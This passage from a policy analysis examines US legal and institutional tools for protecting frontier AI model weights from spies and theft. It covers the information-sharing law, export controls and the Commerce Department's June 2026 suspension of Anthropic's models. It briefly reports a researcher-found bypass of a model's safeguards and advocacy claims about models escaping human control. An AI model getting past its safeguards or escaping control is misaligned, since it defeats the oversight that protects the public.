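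Hiding the source of a warning is fairly easy for technical clues. The NSA might discover an attacker's server through a secret program and release only the server's address. A warning about a person is harder to sanitize. If only two foreign officers know they are trying to recruit a certain engineer, the warning could reveal that one of them is talking to the Americans or has a tapped phone.

The company then has to be able to report back. It might find the server's address in its own logs, along with signs that the attacker had tried to reach its training data. The agencies and the other five developers would want to know, but the company's lawyers would ask whether sharing this information could lead to a lawsuit.

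### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats with the government and with each other. If they follow its rules, the act protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, and exempts what they share from public disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). It also requires agencies to have procedures for sharing classified and unclassified threat information with companies.

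Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years, and since then has renewed it only for months at a time:

| Period | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| Until September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a stopgap spending law |

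The dates of the lapses come from CISA's guidance, as cited in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, described the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry. Retroactivity would help a company that had shared information during a gap, but its lawyers could not have counted on it at the time.

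Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explained that companies and the government could still legally exchange information during a lapse, but the law's protections would not cover new exchanges. Information shared before the lapse stayed protected.

Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Thirty-five industry groups were more worried and pressed Congress in November for a longer renewal (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The industry groups have an interest in keeping their legal protection. Daniel runs a sharing group, so he would probably notice if sharing collapsed. His remark about newcomers matters most for AI, because a young developer is less likely than a bank to have shared threat information for years.

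The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long renewal to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal.

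On December 8, three days before the law was due to expire again, House leaders introduced a spending bill that would extend it once more and fund the government through March 19. A long renewal should become more likely in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

Even a permanent version of the current law would cover only part of what developers need to share. The law deals with cyber threats and does not specifically address AI. It clearly covers information about an attacker's server, but probably not information about a fake recruiter who offers engineers consulting work and never touches a computer network.

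Daniel thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but said Congress should "absolutely" add terms for threats such as distillation attacks. If it did, developers could share information about suspicious customers with much less fear of antitrust suits.

### What auditors have examined

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published a report on AI and cybersecurity on November 20, 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools voluntarily. GAO offered 16 policy options, including long-term liability protection. The report did not mention Order 14409, CISA's new patching rules, or that the 2015 law was three weeks from expiring. GAO studied what the government could do and did not test whether agencies had carried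 out the president's instructions.

Other GAO work is closer to the directives but does not cover their counterintelligence tasks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the AI requirements that laws, executive orders and guidance placed on agencies as of July 2025. The list is a useful checklist, but it does not show whether agencies have met the requirements. In a review of the White House budget office's AI guidance, GAO made two recommendations about privacy risks, and the budget office did not comment on the draft. GAO also studied how 12 agencies used generative AI. Only 11 had inventories of their uses to examine, because the Defense Department is exempt from reporting them.

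Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, have examined the sharing system, and one pressed CISA to decide the future of its automated exchange. Their recent reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the 2015 law, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is reassuring on privacy, the main worry when Congress debated the law, but it doesn't show that the warnings were useful.

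No public audit appears to cover NSM-25's review of intelligence priorities, its list of weak points in the supply chain, or the NSPM-11 partnerships. An inspector general or a congressional committee may have examined them in secret. The Senate's intelligence bill would add several reports to Congress on AI, but intelligence officials would write them about their own work. For example, the NSA director would judge whether the government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose adequately identifies flaws in AI.

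### The case for smaller agencies

The administration argued that a smaller ODNI would work better. In a fact sheet on the 2025 reorganization, ODNI called itself "bloated" and said several of its centers duplicated work done elsewhere. In a statement that ODNI published, Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that Congress had meant the office to be lean. A source told CBS News (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026) that the people removed in June had either no tasks or outdated ones.

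Most of the 200 people who left in June and July 2026 were on loan from other agencies and returned to them, so the government kept their skills. An analyst who returns to the CIA may write more intelligence reports there than at a coordinating office. Even critics of the cuts told Defense One that some reforms could remove barriers to sharing intelligence.

ODNI's promised savings of at least $700 million a year are harder to check. The four closures and mergers for which it gave figures add up to about $86 million, so most of the savings would have to come from staff, contracts and property. The cyber threat center accounted for $10 million.

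Former officials said coordination between that center, the counterintelligence center, the FBI and others had helped uncover Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed campaign that stole Americans' personal data. They also said some allied services had cut back on sharing, partly because they no longer knew whom to call. The officials were anonymous, and some may have been defending their old offices, but an AI company could easily be just as unsure whom to call.

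The best evidence against the deepest cuts is that Trump's own appointee, Clayton, is trying to undo some of them. He has made other cuts himself. He has restricted executive travel, removed a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old files, and cancelled plans for a private dining room and a firing range, as Palmer (2026) reported in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, citing The New York Times. Since he is looking for savings, he presumably wants people back because he found work that nobody was doing. A count of the warnings that companies received before and after the cuts would be better evidence than staff numbers, but neither side has offered one.

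## What a president cannot do without Congress

Whether a president needs a new law depends on what a directive sets out to do. Directing agencies requires almost no new law, because their staff work for the president. Biden, for example, told ODNI to list the weak points in the AI supply chain. Offering help to companies requires an agency with the legal power and money to provide it, and a company that accepts. Compelling a company is harder, because a developer's executives do not work for the president and have to obey only if a law requires it. With more staff, agencies could warn more developers about spies, but they still could not make a developer guard its model weights.

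### The steel mills case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman feared that an impending steelworkers' strike would cause a shortage of weapons, so he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. He found it in neither, and rejected the argument that a commander in chief could seize private mills to prevent a strike.

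Congress had already passed laws on taking over property, including the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, but the government called that act's procedure too slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

Courts now rely heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done. That power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

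No federal statute clearly lets a president order every frontier developer to keep its model weights on machines with no internet connection. Congress has debated several AI safety bills without passing them, and a court might treat that as silence rather than a refusal to grant the power. Even then, the president would have to show that the Constitution grants it. Truman failed to do so in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), when the Supreme Court ruled that he could not seize steel mills during the Korean War.

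In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California distinguished the Pentagon's buying decisions from its commands to private companies. The court said the department is free to choose its own AI supplier. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, and Judge Rita Lin ruled that this exceeded the powers Congress had given him. Lin rejected Anthropic's broader separation-of-powers claim, and the company won on free speech, due process and the wording of particular statutes. This suggests that a developer resisting an order should examine the law behind it and not rely on *Youngstown* alone.

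A president can also set conditions on something a company wants, as Biden did when he offered developers leases on federal land. A president can set conditions on federal contracts too, within limits. In 2021 Biden relied on a law about efficient government purchasing to require federal contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19, but appeals courts in Atlanta, Cincinnati and New Orleans sided with states that objected. A rule that contractors must guard the models they sell to the government has much more to do with purchasing than a vaccine mandate does, but a developer could avoid it by giving up the contract.

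### Three laws a president might try

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat regulate or block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. A president could use it to forbid the sale of model weights to a Chinese company, or the purchase of Chinese servers for an American data center. It is a poor basis for a general security standard because it doesn't cover careless practices in which no foreigner has an interest, such as a developer letting all its American engineers copy the weights. The act also protects the exchange of "informational materials", which is one of the reasons federal courts blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A developer might argue that weights are informational materials.

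Export control law comes closer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to send sensitive technology abroad. Showing that technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, unless the person is a permanent resident. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called model weights the "cleanest fit" for these powers because they are the technology itself.

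Commerce could therefore put model weights under export control and make good security a condition of licenses for developers' foreign engineers. It might, for example, require a company to log every access to the weights. Since frontier developers employ many foreigners, few could easily do without a license. This is probably the nearest thing to a security standard that a president could impose under current law. But a company could avoid the conditions by keeping foreign staff away from the weights, and the conditions would not naturally extend to American insiders. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could make it very difficult for American companies to recruit the foreign experts they depend on.

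The DPA is a weaker basis. It lets the government question companies and put its own orders first, but not set a security standard for a whole industry. Hegseth threatened either to use the act against Anthropic or to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Lin saw a contradiction, because the first threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the second treated it as a danger.

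### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

The administration tested the limits of export control law in June 2026. Anthropic had released two related models, Claude Mythos 5 for selected users and Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, for everyone else. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, reported a possible way around Fable's safeguards that could expose information about software flaws, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

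David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks compared the result of the bypass to an operable cyber weapon. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A person close to the company told The Irish Times that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and had not received detailed concerns beforehand. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

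The events that followed moved quickly:

- On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported.
- On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to a group of trusted partners, which included more than 100 companies and agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees could use it again too.
- On June 30, Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

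Legion then dropped its suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

The Commerce Department uses this type of letter to tell a company privately that it needs a license for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explained that the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

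The fullest account of the legal basis is Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited a power to set temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found several difficulties:

- **Using a model over the internet.** Three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote access to software as something other than an export if the user received no technology or source code. Anthropic's customers received answers, while the weights stayed on servers under the company's control.
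- **The model as technology.** The law covers information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter did not identify that item.
- **The countries.** The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, yet the license requirement also covered users in Canada and Britain.

The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power. Still, Rozenshtein considered the order's legal framework plausible, partly because instructions for a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support to the concern about foreign military intelligence.

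The suspension was about misuse of a model, not theft of its weights, but it shows that the government can stop a developer's product within hours without a new statute. The government did not give Anthropic a security standard to check itself against beforehand. Rozenshtein pointed out that banning foreign employees also risked shutting out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

The government gained commitments from Anthropic as well as a two-week pause. The company promised to let federal officials test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating bypasses, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so the risk of another shutdown gave it a strong reason to cooperate.

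### The limits in Trump's own directives

Ten days before the letter, Trump signed Order 14409, which offers developers voluntary tests of their models. He wrote in section 3(c) that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Alston & Bird, a law firm, read this as a sign that the administration consistently prefers voluntary cooperation.

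The clause stops officials from using section 3 as authority for a licensing system, but it does not take away the powers Congress gave Commerce in export law. Lutnick could therefore require a license for Fable without breaking the order. A developer might fairly see little difference, since it had to turn off its model either way.

Section 3(c) doesn't mention security standards. A rule requiring developers to keep model weights on isolated servers would not be a licensing requirement, provided they could release models without asking permission. But the president would still need a statute authorizing the rule. Trump could remove Section 3(c) with another order, but doing so would give him no more power over developers' servers.

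The security partnerships in NSPM-11 have a simpler limit. They are for "willing" companies, so a developer can decline or stop taking part.

### If one developer declines

Suppose five of six frontier developers accept the NSA's help and the sixth refuses. It may not want officials to see its research, or it may think its own security staff are better. The Congressional Research Service noted that companies taking part in Order 14409's tests might face more probing questions about how they design and train their models, which could be another reason to refuse.

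The government can still warn the sixth company about a foreign spy, and the FBI can investigate if someone commits a crime. Commerce might send the company more questions. But agencies generally can't inspect its network without its consent or a court order, and they can't make it move its weights to safer machines. The White House could threaten its government contracts, if it has any, though Lin's ruling makes it risky to punish a company for criticizing the government.

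Some invented numbers help to show how much the refusal matters. Say each company starts with a 20 percent chance of losing its weights to a spy in a given year, and the NSA's help cuts that to 2 percent. If the thefts are independent of each other, the chance that at least one company loses its weights is:

- no company accepts help: 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74 percent
- five accept: 1 − (0.98⁵ × 0.8) ≈ 28 percent
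- all six accept: 1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11 percent

Partial cooperation is clearly worth having, but most of the remaining risk comes from the one company that refused. The calculation probably understates that risk, because a foreign intelligence service that fails at five companies can put all its effort into the sixth. If the six models are about equally good, the service may need to steal only one.

### Revocation, money and lawsuits

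Even a willing company may hesitate to spend heavily on better-guarded buildings when the next president can cancel the directive. Biden's security conditions for data centers on federal land lasted six months. The help a directive offers may also shrink, because directives provide no money.

A president can reduce the legal risk of sharing information but not remove it. The Justice Department can promise not to bring an antitrust case against developers that share information about suspicious customers. That promise would not bind a state attorney general or a customer who sued because several developers had closed its accounts. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses.

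Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already offers a partial solution. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements among competitors to help with national defense, and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. AI developers might use a similar agreement to share the names of fake recruiters or the tactics of companies that copy their models.

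The procedure takes time, because the Attorney General has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work, and officials have to attend the companies' meetings. It also would not protect a company from every kind of lawsuit. An engineer could still sue for defamation if one developer wrongly described the engineer to the others as a spy.

### What Congress has done and tried

Congress has mostly given instructions to agencies and their contractors. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, it told the Pentagon to develop security standards for companies that supply it with AI, covering insider threats, tampered components and theft. Those standards could bind a developer that wanted Pentagon contracts. The NSA pilot program in the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would only offer developers information. Neither measure would require a developer without government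 contracts to improve its defenses.

Members of both parties have gone further in separate bills, mainly to deal with dangerous models:

- On June 4, 2026, a bipartisan House group published a 269-page draft with rules for testing frontier models. It would also bar states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
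- In July, House members proposed a power to shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported. Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill with a similar purpose in mid-September, but the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) has an account of the attempt).
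- On September 18, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. Developers would have to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.
- On November 19, three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, reports of incidents, fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

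On September 29, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which lets one senator block a bill. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Warner would keep trying. Also on September 29, Trump and six companies signed their voluntary safety accord.

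Cruz had been negotiating a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Those talks had stalled, and there would be no committee vote before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Senators had earlier discussed a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Such a duty could cover theft without mentioning it, because a company that left its weights on an open server would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

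California already has a law that directly addresses theft, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a company can promise little. But a company that promises insider monitoring and then drops it breaks the law, which was not the case under Biden's reporting order.

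That duty may not last. In December 2025, Trump created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The House draft of June could also suspend California's rules. If Congress suspended them without passing a federal rule on weights, developers might have fewer legal duties to guard against spies than now.

### Partnership and statutory duties

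The best case for voluntary partnership starts with the candor it encourages. A developer will show its weak points to officials who can help fix them, but if the same officials can fine it, its lawyers will want to approve everything it tells them. The NSA learned of the companies' progress in breaking encryption because the companies volunteered it. Developers also have good commercial reasons to protect models that cost billions of dollars to build, and they know their own systems better than any regulator.

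Fixed rules can go wrong in this field. As late as July 2026, NIST had only a draft threat analysis for AI data centers. If Congress had written detailed rules in 2023, it might have focused on the copying of model weights and missed distillation. Such rules might also lead a small company to spend its security budget on passing inspections. By contrast, agencies can start a partnership in weeks, change it when the threat changes and drop it if it fails.

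The case for legal duties is that even sensibly managed developers have too little reason to spend money on security, because other people bear most of the harm from a theft. If China's military obtains a model that can attack power stations, the developer loses only some revenue. Competition makes this worse, because careful controls on access to weights slow researchers down and can let less careful rivals get ahead. A common minimum standard would reduce that disadvantage, and it would apply to the company that declined the NSA's help.

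Supporters of legislation also cite companies' behavior. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding standards and independent audits, writing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Their evidence was mainly about models that had escaped human control, so it supports rules on testing more directly than rules on theft.

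The Fable episode weakens the claim that developers now have a purely voluntary system. Anthropic declined a request to withdraw a model, then received an order that it had 90 minutes to obey. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as preferring "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found too risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Large companies sometimes ask for regulation that their smaller rivals can't afford, but the order showed another reason a company might want rules it can read in advance.

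The strongest parts of the two arguments are compatible. Congress could require the few companies with the most capable models to meet a minimum standard for protecting model weights, let NIST update the details, and separate the officials who advise companies from those who fine them. Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use them to punish the people who file them.

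Security standards also have a precedent. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required high-risk chemical plants to protect their stocks against theft and sabotage, and inspected them for compliance. Congress let the department's authority for this expire in July 2023.
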